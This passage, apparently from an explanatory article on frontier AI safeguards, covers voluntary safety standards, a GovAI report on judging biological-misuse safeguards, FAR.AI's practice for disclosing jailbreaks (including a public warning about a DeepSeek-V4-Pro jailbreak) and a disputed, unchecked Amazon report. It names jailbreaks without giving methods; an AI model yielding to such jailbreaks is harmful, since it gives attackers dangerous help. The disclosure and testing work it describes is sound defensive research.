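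The standard is voluntary. ARI points out that no law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks of its models, and that all three leading developers have weakened or worked around their own commitments in the past two years. In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, similarly finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or how much stronger they should become as models improve. It makes seven recommendations towards a standard.

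### What researchers withhold

Researchers who find a jailbreak must decide whom to tell and how much detail to give. FAR.AI reports a weakness to the developer when the developer can fix it. When nobody can, as with copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, FAR.AI tells the wider community so that companies using the model can add their own protection. Attackers can read the same warning, but the DeepSeek-V4-Pro jailbreak was already on social media, so withholding the warning would mainly have kept defenders uninformed.

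FAR.AI published the success rates from its comparison of leading models but removed details that might help someone repeat the attacks. It gave the models' developers a full version before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Governments, AI safety institutes, other leading developers and established security researchers can request that version but must explain how they intend to use it. FAR.AI also held some attacks back from its tests.

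Officials, Anthropic and Moussouris all drew conclusions from the Amazon report, which almost nobody else could check. Because the evidence is still private, the public can't tell whether the most disputed script tested a repair or was a working attack. An independent laboratory could have reproduced the finding and published how many attempts succeeded, how difficult the code was and how other models performed, without releasing the prompts.
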